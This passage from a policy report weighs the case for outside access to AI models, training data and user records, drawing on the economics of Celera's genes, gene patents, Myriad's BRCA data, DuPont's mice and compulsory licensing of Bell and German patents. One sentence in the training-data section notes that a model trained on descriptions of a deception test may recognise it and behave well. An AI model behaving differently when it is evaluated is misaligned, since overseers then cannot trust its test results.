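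The fixed part is another difficulty, since in the example it charges the author $500. If the authors are entirely original, the fixed parts can never add up to a net payment to them, because the price per unit already gives them the full value of their work. Dai and colleagues object to letting the AI company run such a scheme itself, partly because authors would have to pay up front. An intermediary would have to deduct the charge from later payments instead.

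The model also leaves out the effect on new AI companies. An intermediary that represented most authors could demand a fee that only the largest developers could afford. It would probably need an antitrust exemption, which Congress could grant on the condition that it offer small companies a revenue-based royalty and universities free access.

### Why safety researchers want training data

A model can do well on a test because its developer trained it on the answers. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote a new set of school mathematics problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models showed little decline. Anyone with the training data could have searched it for the old questions. Such contamination is a greater concern in safety tests, because a model trained on descriptions of a test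 for deception may recognise the test and behave well.

Training data can also show where a dangerous ability comes from. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models kept their other abilities and resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of further training on it. The researchers could do this because they controlled the data and trained the models from scratch. Outsiders can't check whether a frontier company's filters work as well as these did.

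Public access to training data has also exposed problems in it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a public list of links to about 5 billion images that developers had used to train image generators. LAION withdrew the list and released a cleaned version the next year. The public list might also have led abusers to the images, but a company with a similar private collection could keep using it without outsiders finding out.

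### What companies disclose

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they publish about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, although Stanford changed the criteria between editions. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition.

OpenAI met only one of the 20 criteria on training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3 and o4-mini. The company named its web crawler and explained how website owners can block it. It also said it uses public web pages, licensed material and information from its users, but did not disclose which sources it licenses, which products supply user data, how much data it has or whether any outsider can examine it. OpenAI has since agreed to show selected training data to some of its embedded evaluators.

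Trade secrecy explains part of this. The mix of sources and the methods for filtering them affect how good a model is, so publishing them in detail would help rivals. But for the index, companies need only report the amount of data to one significant figure, such as 3 trillion tokens, which would be of little use to a rival. The index also covers how companies notify users that their data may be used for training, which can't be much of a secret if users are notified.

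Copyright suits give companies another reason to say little about their training data. In 2023 Meta disclosed that it had trained its first Llama model on Books3, a collection of pirated books, and authors used this disclosure in the suit that Chhabria later decided. For Llama 2, Meta mentioned only "publicly available sources". A clear rule on training with copyrighted work, whichever side it favoured, would weaken this reason for secrecy, at least for future models.

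The EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. Under the official template, they list the main public datasets and the web domains from which they took the most text, but not individual works. A researcher could learn from the summary that a company had copied a site that hosts a safety test, but not whether the test questions remained in the training data after filtering.

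### Records of real use

User records show how a model has behaved in actual use, which tests can only help predict. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. OpenAI also said that a newer model gave far fewer unsatisfactory answers in such conversations. Outsiders could not check either claim without access to OpenAI's records.

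Companies publish mostly statistics. Anthropic has released datasets that show how often people use Claude for different kinds of work, and OpenAI published a study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations with an outside economist as a co-author. Automated classifiers sorted the messages, so the researchers didn't have to read them. These releases contain much more information about jobs than about harm.

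Researchers have therefore collected conversations themselves. To build the WildChat dataset, a team led by the Allen Institute for AI offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share what they wrote, and gathered a million conversations. The dataset is probably a poor sample for studying suicidal users or criminals, who have good reason to avoid a service that publishes their messages.

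Privacy is the best argument against releasing ordinary users' conversations. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters identified one of the users within days. People tell chatbots more than they tell search engines, and a description of someone's illness or marriage is still there after the names are removed.

Privacy is a weaker argument against controlled access. In January 2026 Judge Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs in the copyright case 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had objected on privacy grounds, but the court thought that removing those details and limiting who could see the records were enough. The newspapers in the case can therefore search the conversations for copied articles, but psychiatrists who want to study whether ChatGPT encourages delusions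 have no similar right.

Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold user records, which help them improve their products. This advantage can outlast other forms of protection, as with Myriad Genetics's private database of gene variants. Sharing counts of harmful conversations would give rivals little of this advantage, but it could embarrass the company.

### The EU rule for large platforms

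The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, often Ireland's because many large platforms have their European headquarters there. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern a systemic risk, such as harm to children or elections.

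The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to give the researchers what they need, and the regulator decides on the request. In OpenAI's pilots, the company chooses the evaluators and decides on their requests for more access.

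Enforcement has been slow. Researchers could not request non-public data until 29 October 2025, and even the simpler right to public data, which dates from 2023, worked badly. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request data and often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. A company that expects no penalty for two years may find obstruction worthwhile.

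The rule was also written for social media and search, so it only partly covers chatbots. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, but that figure doesn't cover everything people do with ChatGPT. An equivalent rule for chatbots would need stricter privacy protection, because most chatbot conversations are private, whereas most social media research concerns public posts. Researchers could submit a classifier that detects, for example, when a chatbot agrees with a delusion. The company would run it on its own servers and return only counts, and a regulator could check a sample to confirm the company ran it honestly.

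## Human genes and laboratory mice: research after access was opened

Nobody knows how much research AI companies prevent by keeping models and records to themselves, because nobody can count the studies outsiders would otherwise have done. Economists have come closer to measuring this kind of effect in genetics. Around 2000, companies restricted access to some human genes and laboratory mice but not others, so economists could compare what scientists did with each group. This comparison is called a natural experiment. It resembles a medical trial, except that nobody assigned the genes or mice to groups at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

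### Celera's genes

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to read the whole sequence of human DNA by 2005. From 1996 its laboratories had to post each new sequence online within 24 hours. In 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to sequence the genome in three years. Both projects published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing. The public project continued until April 2003 and by then had covered every gene in Celera's draft.

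In between, Celera controlled the genes that only it had sequenced. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) describes the terms. Anyone could view the data free after agreeing not to sell or redistribute it, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data also had to negotiate a licence. Customers knew the sequences would be free within two years but signed up anyway because, according to Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it".

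Williams compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had controlled with 2,851 others sequenced in 2001. She counted later papers on each gene, and checked whether researchers had linked it to a disease or other trait and whether any laboratory used it in a diagnostic test. The last column of the table shows the gap that remains after adjusting for the number of papers on each gene before 2001, as a share of the average for all genes.

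| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Gap after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15% |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% | 35% |
| A well-established link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% | 21% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 23% |

Williams sums this up as a loss of 20 to 30 percent, which is fair for the last two rows but a little generous for papers.

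The adjustment matters because Celera's genes were less promising from the start. Some public laboratories started with genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, which left Celera with more of the obscure ones. Adjusting for earlier papers reduces the gap in later papers from 0.88 per gene to 0.33. But earlier papers are only a rough guide to a gene's promise, so some of the remaining gap may also be unrelated to Celera's terms.

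Two further tests deal with this problem. One follows the same genes over time. The number of papers about a Celera gene rose in the first year after the gene became public and stayed at the higher level. There was no burst of papers immediately after the change, as there would have been if scientists had done the work earlier and waited to publish. However, research on any newly sequenced gene may grow as scientists become familiar with it, and this test can't entirely separate that growth from the effect of open access.

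The other test, the most convincing, compares Celera's genes only with each other. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications don't predict which genes were re-sequenced first. The number of papers rose in 2002 for the first group and in 2003 for the second, and then the yearly numbers converged. Yet years later the second group had fewer known links to traits. Williams could not reject the possibility that one extra year of exclusive control had caused the permanent loss of a year of research, although the gap between the groups was statistically significant in only some years.

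These findings don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera, since without it nobody would have had those 1,682 sequences in 2001. Many observers also credit Celera with getting the public project to move its deadline from 2005 to 2003, which would have brought forward the sequencing of the other 94 percent of genes too. Williams compares what happened with a world in which Celera did the same work and gave the results away, perhaps because a government had paid it a lump sum. The loss could be smaller than it looks even by that comparison, because scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied others instead.

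Licensing should in theory have prevented the loss, but Celera seems to have negotiated most of its licences after the other company had spent money on research, which weakened that company's bargaining position. A company that approached Celera earlier had to reveal its idea to a firm developing its own gene-based products. Academics formally faced fewer restrictions, but many hoped to commercialise their work eventually, and it wasn't clear where non-commercial research ended. One scientist told Williams that she didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

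### Gene patents

Celera also applied for patents on its genes but mostly failed to get them, while other organisations succeeded. A patent lasts about ten times as long as Celera's control did, so one might expect gene patents to have done more damage.

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences claimed in US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. They found that patented genes looked more valuable than other genes even before anyone patented them, the reverse of the problem with Celera's genes. A simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes would make patents look harmless, or even helpful, because promising genes attract both patents and research.

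They first compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. These groups should be more alike, because someone had thought each gene was worth the cost of applying. But the patent office may have approved the better applications.

Their second method used the fact that some patent examiners approve applications more readily than others. If applications are assigned to examiners largely by chance, then chance also partly determines which genes are patented. Suppose lenient examiners approve 80 percent of applications and strict ones 60 percent, and genes handled by lenient examiners later attract an average of 1.9 papers, compared with 2.0 for those handled by strict ones. The additional patents, on 20 percent of the genes, would have to account for the whole difference of 0.1 papers, so each patent would reduce the number of papers on a gene by 0.1 ÷ 0.2 =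 0.5.

Those figures are invented. In the real data, both methods indicated that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research and development.

The examiner method could be biased if lenient examiners also allow broader claims, but that ought to exaggerate the harm, and Sampat and Williams found hardly any. A bigger limitation is that the method measures the effect of borderline patents, which one examiner would grant and another refuse. It provides less evidence about patents that every examiner would have granted.

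Two years of Celera's contract did more harm than patents did, perhaps partly because scientists often don't know about patents. In a 2005 survey by John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen, only about 5 percent of academic biomedical researchers regularly checked for patents that might affect their work. But nobody could use Celera's data without first agreeing to the company's terms. A patent owner also has to find an infringer and decide whether a university laboratory is worth suing, whereas a company that holds the data can refuse to supply it.

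Disclosure may matter too. The US patent office publishes most applications 18 months after filing, including those it later rejects. Scientists can read about the gene in either case, so comparing granted and rejected applications mainly measures the effect of the legal right to exclude others. It doesn't show what would have happened if applicants had kept their sequences secret. Licensing might also explain some of the difference, if patent owners offered easier terms than Celera, but few licences are public. Celera's contract differed from a patent in many ways, and the two studies can't establish which mattered most.

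The average could also hide a few patents that mattered a lot.

### Myriad's patents and its private data

Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2. Women with a harmful variant of either gene have a 40 to 80 percent lifetime chance of breast cancer and an 11 to 40 percent chance of ovarian cancer, according to *Consistency of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Variant Classifications Among Clinical Diagnostic Laboratories*. Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues (2024) recount in *Sorry you asked?* that Myriad used warning letters and two lawsuits to force commercial competitors out of the US market by 1998. The price of its full test then rose from $2,400 to around $4,100, while sequencing became much cheaper.

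On 13 June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a naturally occurring piece of DNA merely by isolating it. Justice Thomas announced the decision shortly after 10:30 a.m., and by noon two companies, which had clearly been waiting for the ruling, were offering BRCA tests. By May 2022, 43 companies offered panels of tests for hereditary breast and gynaecological cancers. Some of this would have happened without the ruling, because the cost of sequencing a genome fell 10,000-fold between 2006 and 2015 and laboratories were moving to testing many genes at once. One laboratory's medical director told Cook-Deegan and colleagues, "We were going to do it anyway".

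Myriad lost its monopoly on testing that day, but it kept its data. In 2004 it had stopped sharing most of its findings with public databases. Because it tested nearly all American patients, it had seen many rare variants that no other laboratory could interpret.

A BRCA test looks for differences from the usual sequence of the two genes. Most differences are harmless and some are dangerous. If there isn't enough evidence to tell which, the laboratory reports a variant of uncertain significance. *Variants of uncertain significance in BRCA* explains that this result doesn't clearly indicate whether the patient's cancer risk is higher. A woman with a clearly harmful variant may decide to have her breasts or ovaries removed. When the result is uncertain, the patient has to make the same decision without knowing whether her variant is harmful, even though another laboratory may have seen it in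 enough families to settle the question.

Myriad claimed that 3 percent of its tests gave uncertain results, compared with about 20 percent at most European laboratories, according to *Our Shared Code*. If so, 170 more patients in every thousand would get an uncertain result in Europe. That difference probably overstates how much Myriad's private data helped patients. Myriad sold the test and had a commercial interest in reporting a low rate, the laboratories may have served different populations, and a laboratory can lower its rate by classifying variants more readily. *Commercial Opportunities and Ethical Pitfalls in Personalized Medicine* puts the share of high-risk women with an uncertain result at 7 to 15 percent.

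The company had a case for keeping the data to itself. It said in a court filing, described by the law firm Foley & Lardner, that a $100 million investment had helped build the database. *Big Data Sharing* reports that some professionals think interpreting a complete genome costs ten times as much as sequencing it. AJMC's *A Year After Supreme Court Ruling* reports the argument that rivals would have to rely on small public databases "fraught with errors", which could lead them to tell a patient that a harmless variant was dangerous.

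That was a reasonable criticism of the public databases, but Myriad was in the best position to correct them and chose not to.

Others began rebuilding the data without Myriad. The geneticist Robert Nussbaum organised a project in which clinics contributed the reports Myriad had sent them, with patients' names removed. Myriad's new competitors each had much less data than Myriad but could hope to catch up by pooling it, so most shared variants through ClinVar, a US government database that opened in 2013, and BRCA Exchange, an international one.

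BRCA Exchange's first release, in October 2016, listed 11,923 variants, still fewer than Myriad had. By March 2024 it listed 72,467. Many of these are still unclassified, so the number of useful answers has grown by less than the total has. Even so, any laboratory can now look up a rare variant in one place. In 2015 most rare variants were in only one of five major databases, some of which charged for access.

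Myriad's advantage in data therefore outlasted its patents by at least three years. Cook-Deegan had predicted something like this in 2013, when he told *Our Shared Code* that "Databases and trade secrets" don't expire as patents do. His later article is more optimistic and describes how pooled data would gradually eliminate the advantage. Both views can be right, but pooling required rivals with patients of their own to test, and Myriad had almost no such rivals in the United States while its patents were in force.

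The ruling may have discouraged investment. Cook-Deegan and colleagues cite an estimate by Sasha Hoyt that venture capital funding for diagnostic technologies was nearly $9.3 billion lower in the four years after *Mayo*, a related 2012 Supreme Court decision, than it would otherwise have been. They object that the estimate leaves out other events that could have deterred investors, such as a change in how Medicare paid for genetic tests and the collapse of the blood-testing company Theranos in a fraud scandal. The number of genetic tests on the market still grew, from 74,000 in 2018 to 175,000 a few years later.

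Many of those tests came from hospitals and established companies that didn't need venture capital. Start-ups may well have suffered, and a count of tests can't show whether they would have invented something better. This is about the best evidence the genetics cases offer on the incentive to create a first product, and it is inconclusive.

### DuPont's mice

In the mouse case, unlike Myriad's, the owner agreed to open access. In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of engineered mice. OncoMice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. Cre-lox mice let scientists remove or insert a piece of DNA at a chosen place in the genome, even in mature tissue such as the liver.

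Academics made many of these mice themselves but still needed DuPont's permission to pass them on. The geneticist Klaus Rajewsky had to fill in a DuPont form every time a colleague requested one of his, according to The Scientist's *Ongoing Battle Over Transgenic Mice*. Researchers also had to buy costly licences and report their progress every year, and DuPont claimed rights over products from their work.

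The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, negotiated an end to most of these restrictions for academics. It reached an agreement with DuPont on Cre-lox in 1998, and NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999) covered OncoMice from 1 July 1999. Researchers could then get the mice from the nonprofit Jackson Laboratory by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee. DuPont gave up its claims on later academic discoveries but kept its commercial rights. A DuPont vice president called the Cre-lox deal "a role model" in The Scientist's *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*.

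To study what happened next, Murray, Aghion and their co-authors linked 2,171 engineered mice to the articles that first described them, as the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains. Scientists who use a mouse customarily cite that first article, so citations record later research. The agreements covered about a tenth of the mice. Most of the others were knock-out mice, in which scientists have disabled a gene. The knock-out method was also patented, but the patent's owner never enforced it against academics, so nothing changed for those mice in 1998 or 1999.

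Citations to any article rise and fall as it ages, so the economists compared citations to articles on the DuPont mice with citations to articles on other mice. Citations to the DuPont articles increased relative to the others after the agreements. Williams, citing a 2008 draft of the study, gives the increase as 20 to 40 percent, similar to her own result for Celera's genes.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), a later draft, reports that most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had never cited the mouse before. The citing papers appeared in a wider range of journals and had more keywords not previously connected with that mouse. Under the old rules, a laboratory that already had a licence could continue its usual work, but the rules were a greater obstacle to someone with an odd idea that would probably fail, since they had to pay before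 they could test it.

Cre-lox mice had been hard to get at all before the agreements, and their extra citations afterwards came mainly from basic research journals. Scientists could already get OncoMice but needed separate licences as they moved towards applications, and the extra citations for those mice came from applied journals. In both cases, research grew where the old restrictions had been tightest, which makes it more likely that the agreements caused the increase.

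Cre-lox could still have become popular in the late 1990s for purely scientific reasons, and a comparison with knock-out mice wouldn't rule that out. This is less of a worry because the timing of the agreements was a surprise. Citations could also have increased without any more research, if scientists who had been using the mice without permission became willing to say so. Some laboratories may have switched from knock-out mice to the newly available ones, which would make the gap between the groups larger than the true gain. The study cannot separate the effects of lower fees, simpler paperwork and a central supplier, because all three arrived together.

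The 2009 draft includes a small model of how openness affects the value of an early discovery. Research takes two stages, and each succeeds with probability *p*. The finished product is worth *V*, and each stage costs *w* in wages. The discovery is worth

*pA*(*pV* − *ψ* − *w*) − *w*

where *A* is the chance that someone suitable takes up the second stage and *ψ* is the gain that openness shifts to that person. Openness raises both.

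Let *p* be one half, *V* $100 million and *w* $5 million. If the owner keeps the discovery closed, so that *ψ* is zero and *A* is 0.5, it is worth $6.25 million. Suppose openness shifts $10 million to the follow-on researcher. If it also raises *A* to 0.8, the discovery is worth $9 million and the owner gains by opening it. If *A* rises only to 0.6, the value falls to $5.5 million. Openness is therefore most attractive to owners who don't know who could use their discovery, and less attractive to a company like Myriad that knows exactly what its data is for.

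In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) add that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. That is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about companies' incentives. Academics made many of these mice, and openness probably increased their rewards, which were publications and grants. DuPont had acquired its rights years before the agreements, so the study can't show whether a company would pay to develop a tool like Cre-lox if it expected to have to share it with universities.

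### Lessons for closed models

A closed AI model is more like Celera's or Myriad's data than like a patented gene. Biologists could ignore gene patents, and most seem to have done so, but AI researchers without a model's weights can't do the work that requires them. The reassuring result on gene patents is therefore a poor argument for secrecy in AI, though it suggests that patents on published AI methods would do little harm to research.

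The mouse study is most relevant to who should get deep access. For its first embedded assessments, OpenAI chose four organisations already known for this kind of work, which is a sensible way to start an audit. But if AI research is like mouse research, much of what restricted access prevents is work by people whom no company would think to invite, and who wouldn't spend months negotiating over an idea that might fail. A standard application form and a shared host, like the Jackson Laboratory for mice, would help them more than another set of individually negotiated agreements. The host could run the model and let approved researchers examine its activations, as the National Deep Inference Fabric already does with open models.

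Clear terms would also help. Celera officially allowed academic research but still seems to have deterred some academics, who weren't sure what counted as academic research. A developer that welcomes safety research but bans work on "competing" models leaves graduate students similarly unsure whether their work is allowed.

The comparison does not hold for misuse. A criminal has little use for a gene sequence or a laboratory mouse, so a one-page form was enough for DuPont and NIH. A company that offers a model without its cybersecurity safeguards has to check who is asking, and the checks will deter some newcomers, the group that benefited most in the mouse case. But the company need not vet everyone, because someone who wants counts of harmful conversations, or an early checkpoint of a weak model, poses much less risk than someone who wants Mythos with its filters off.

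Genes also remain available while researchers wait for access. The genes that the public project re-sequenced in 2003 were the same as they had been in 2001, so scientists could still do the studies they had put off. A closed model may be gone within a year or two, so a researcher who has to wait may never get to do the study. However, a finding about a retired model is worth less than a finding about a human gene, and researchers can often use an open-weight model instead, much as biologists may have turned to other genes. A count of the missing papers on Claude or GPT would therefore exaggerate the loss to research on how models work in general. But no other model can substitute when the question is what a particular company's training did to its model.

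DuPont could also let mice circulate among universities because its patents still covered commercial use, so a drug company that obtained one would need a licence. Legal rights in model weights are much less certain. If a developer's weights leaked from a university, the developer might have no good claim against a rival that used them, so it can reasonably insist on keeping the weights on its own machines or with a host it trusts.

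## The 1956 order that opened Bell's patents

DuPont kept its commercial rights when it opened its mice to academics. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, gave up much more in 1956, when it settled an antitrust suit by letting almost any company use its existing patents for free. This was a compulsory licence, a government order that lets others use an invention without the owner's consent, free or for a set fee. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found that the licence led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Their earlier draft (2017) gives the history and the detailed figures.

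### The case and the settlement

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of the local ones. The local companies bought all their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric, which made more than 90 percent of American telecommunications equipment. Bell Labs did the system's research and invented the transistor and the solar cell, among much else.

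The government sued in January 1949, alleging that Bell shut rivals out of the equipment market through exclusive contracts and by refusing to license patents. It wanted Western Electric separated from AT&T and split into three competing companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against this. In 1954 Bell itself proposed to license its patents at reasonable royalties instead. Early that year, as the two sides began to discuss a settlement, AT&T's shares outperformed those of other large companies by about 11 percent. Investors apparently cared far more about keeping the company whole than about its patents.

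The settlement came on 24 January 1956 as a consent decree, which a court approves and enforces. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of royalties and its later ones for reasonable fees. The free patents made up 1.3 percent of all US patents in force. Bell also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications, but it kept Western Electric. A congressional subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit".

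### Who used the patents

An inventor who builds on an earlier patent has to cite it even if it is free to use, so Watzinger and colleagues used citations to measure follow-on innovation. They matched each Bell patent issued before 1949 with other companies' patents from the same year and technology class that had been cited equally often before the suit. The sample had 4,533 Bell patents and about 70,000 others. The two groups were cited at nearly the same rate until 1954. The Bell patents were then cited more often until about 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

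| Who cited Bell's patents | Change in citations, 1955 to 1960 |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone outside Bell | Up 17% |
| Young, small companies and individual inventors | Up 32% |
| Older or larger companies | Up 6%, possibly by chance |
| Four large companies that already shared patents with Bell | No measurable change |
| Bell itself | Down by about a third |

The four large companies are a useful check. If some scientific advance had made Bell's old patents more valuable in the late 1950s, those companies should have cited them more too.

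Small inventors accounted for about 70 percent of the increase in citations to Bell's patents, though they made only a third of the citations. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of sales. Companies that offered their own patents in exchange paid less, but start-ups had few to offer.

The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) values the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion. This is an upper bound because it assumes nobody would have made any of these inventions without the decree.

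The draft also reports a larger, longer-lasting effect. In narrow technology fields that contained a free Bell patent, patent applications by other companies rose by 25 percent relative to similar fields without one. This figure is much less convincing, because the Bell fields started with more than four times as many applications per year and the estimate assumes that both groups would have grown by the same number of patents without the decree. If they would have grown by the same percentage instead, the draft's averages imply a gain of only about 6 percent.

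### Patents without customers

Forty-two percent of the free patents were in telecommunications, but almost all the additional citations came from other industries, such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and cars. A manufacturer could now build a telephone with Bell's technology, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones to their lines. A witness told Congress that permission to use the patents was "rather a useless thing" without a market for the product.

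The evidence that telecommunications gained nothing from the decree is weaker than it seems, at least for small inventors. They made 0.3 additional citations a year per hundred Bell patents in that industry, compared with 1.1 in all other industries. But the expected numbers without the decree were about 0.9 and 3.5, so both rose by roughly a third. The increase in telecommunications is small enough to be chance, so the data are consistent with either no effect or the same proportional effect as in other industries.

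The stronger evidence comes from Bell's breakup, which opened the market. The government sued Bell again in 1974, on much the same grounds, and this time won a breakup. The local companies became independent on 1 January 1984 and could buy equipment from anyone. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, report that Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. Patenting in telecommunications rose by 19 percent relative to similar technologies. Together, the two cases make a good argument that free patents do little for companies that can't reach customers.

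### Bell's own research

Bell built less on its older inventions after 1956, but it didn't shrink its laboratory. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, and AT&T's reported research spending held steady at about 0.5 percent of revenue through 1960. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that Bell's patent output was only slightly lower than it would have been without the order. Because Bell could no longer enter other industries, it moved more of its research into telecommunications.

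The 1956 order is an unusual test of incentives because regulators let AT&T charge telephone customers enough to cover its costs and earn a set return, so it could pay for research whether or not its patents made money. AT&T could also still charge royalties on new patents, and it had no products to protect in the industries that gained most from the order. A frontier AI developer has no guaranteed return, and an order that opened its models would expose its main product to competition.

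Bell probably stalled its pending patent applications because patents issued after the decree could still earn royalties. From the first half of 1955, its applications became less likely than other companies' to turn into patents in a given year.

### German patents after the First World War

German chemical companies are a better test, because no regulator guaranteed their profits. The United States confiscated all enemy-owned patents in 1918, including more than 4,500 for chemicals. Starting in 1919, a foundation licensed hundreds of them to American companies, most of them by 1922.

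In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry that contained a licensed patent with about 6,900 that didn't. Patents by American inventors rose by about 20 percent in the licensed fields. French inventors, who couldn't get these licences, showed no similar gain.

The full effect didn't appear until the early 1930s, because the patents left out much of what a manufacturer needed to know. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company bought Bayer's American machinery as well as its patents but couldn't work out how to make most of the drugs, because the United States had jailed or deported the German supervisors. BASF had described the temperatures and pressures for making ammonia in detail but avoided saying which catalysts it used.

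*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (2015), by Baten, Bianchi and Moser, found more patenting in Germany after 1918, although losing the American patents might have discouraged German companies from doing more research. The later version, *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (2017), notes that compulsory licensing can reduce the expected return on research but can also stimulate research by increasing competition.

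| What they compared | Increase in German patenting |
| --- | --- |
| Fields with licensed patents and other fields | 28% |
| The same, counting only patents that owners renewed for at least five years | 17% |
| Companies whose patents were licensed and other German companies, within licensed fields | 91% |
| The same, with data only up to 1924 | 35% |

The 35 percent figure is more reliable than the 91 percent figure because the largest companies began to combine into the IG Farben group at the end of 1924, and for later years the economists had to estimate which of these companies each patent belonged to. The gap between 28 and 17 percent suggests that some of the additional patents had little value and were perhaps filed to obstruct rivals.

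These results count against the claim that compulsory licensing always destroys the incentive to invent. But the companies lost only their American patents. They could still use their German patents to keep imitators out of their home market, and their American rivals needed years to learn the chemistry. An AI developer that had to hand over its weights would have neither advantage.

### What an AI order would have to include

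The Bell decree removed a legal obstacle to using published inventions. The main obstacle with closed models is secrecy, so an order that only required a developer to license its patents would achieve little. A useful order would have to make the developer hand over what it keeps secret or provide a service.

| What the order opens | What a licensee could do | What it would still lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
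| Patents | Use published methods | Weights, data and unpublished methods |
| Use of outputs to train rival models | Distil the model | A guaranteed supply of answers, unless the developer must keep serving it |
| Weights | Run and alter the current model | The means to train a successor |
| Training code, data and records | Try to repeat or improve the training | Chips and the engineers' experience |

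Weights would transfer more easily than German chemistry did. A company with the weights and enough chips can run the model without understanding how the developer made it, so it would avoid failures like Du Pont's green indigo. But the weights wouldn't give it the ability to train a successor, and it might be in Winthrop's position as soon as it tried.

Bell had shown how a company can pass on that kind of knowledge. In 1952, with the antitrust suit still pending, it offered its transistor patents to any company that paid $25,000 in advance against royalties. It also ran a nine-day course for more than 100 people from about 40 companies. Jack Kilby, an engineer who learned about transistors this way, later co-invented the integrated circuit. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found a jump in patents that built on the transistor.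 Companies that attended the courses had the largest increase relative to their usual patenting, but those that did not attend produced most of the total increase. Both the teaching and the licences therefore seem to have mattered.

A later cut in royalties led to no further increase. An AI order could therefore probably include a modest fee and keep much of the benefit. Bell's advance payment is worth about $245,000 in today's money. A fee high enough to repay a $1.5 billion training bill might exclude small companies, which gained most from Bell's patents.

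A start-up with a licensed model would also need customers, and the developer might compete for them with its own products. Companies that built on Bell's patents outside telecommunications didn't have to compete with Bell, because the decree kept it out of their industries. That ban may have encouraged start-ups as much as the free patents did, and the citation study can't separate the two effects. Safety researchers have nothing to sell, so access to the weights and training records could be enough for much of their work.

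### A single order or a standing policy

An order that opens inventions after a company has paid for them can't undo that investment, but it could discourage future investment by leading investors to expect another order. In the example from the start of the report, a model costs $1,500 million to train and earns its monopolist $2,025 million above serving costs. A surprise order on launch day that forced the price down to the serving cost would add about $1,012 million in value from use that the monopoly price would have prevented. But if fear of another order stopped one similar model from being built, the company and its users would together lose about $1,537 million.

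Even the risk of an order can deter investors. If they thought an order had more than a 26 percent chance of arriving on launch day, they would expect to lose money on the model. If only three in four training runs succeed, a chance of just over 1 percent would be enough to make them expect a loss. A later order would do much less damage. If everyone knew that the model would open three quarters of the way through its commercial life, the company would still earn $1,519 million, barely enough to cover a successful training run.

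Neither historical case shows what happens when inventors expect such a policy. The confiscation depended on a war, and German inventors went back to filing American patents soon afterwards, which suggests they didn't expect another confiscation. The Bell decree was less isolated, since IBM accepted compulsory licensing in 1956 and RCA in 1958. Other dominant companies may have begun to worry about their own patents, but a study of citations to Bell's patents wouldn't show whether those companies cut back on research.

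Watzinger and colleagues cite a 2012 theoretical model by Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit in which every company must license its current and future patents for a fee. Companies that are behind catch up, and the closer competition makes companies invest more in research. But leaders also keep their profitable positions for less time, which makes companies invest less. The Bell decree mostly produced the first effect, because Bell wasn't competing in the industries that gained and the start-ups there could fully protect their own new inventions.

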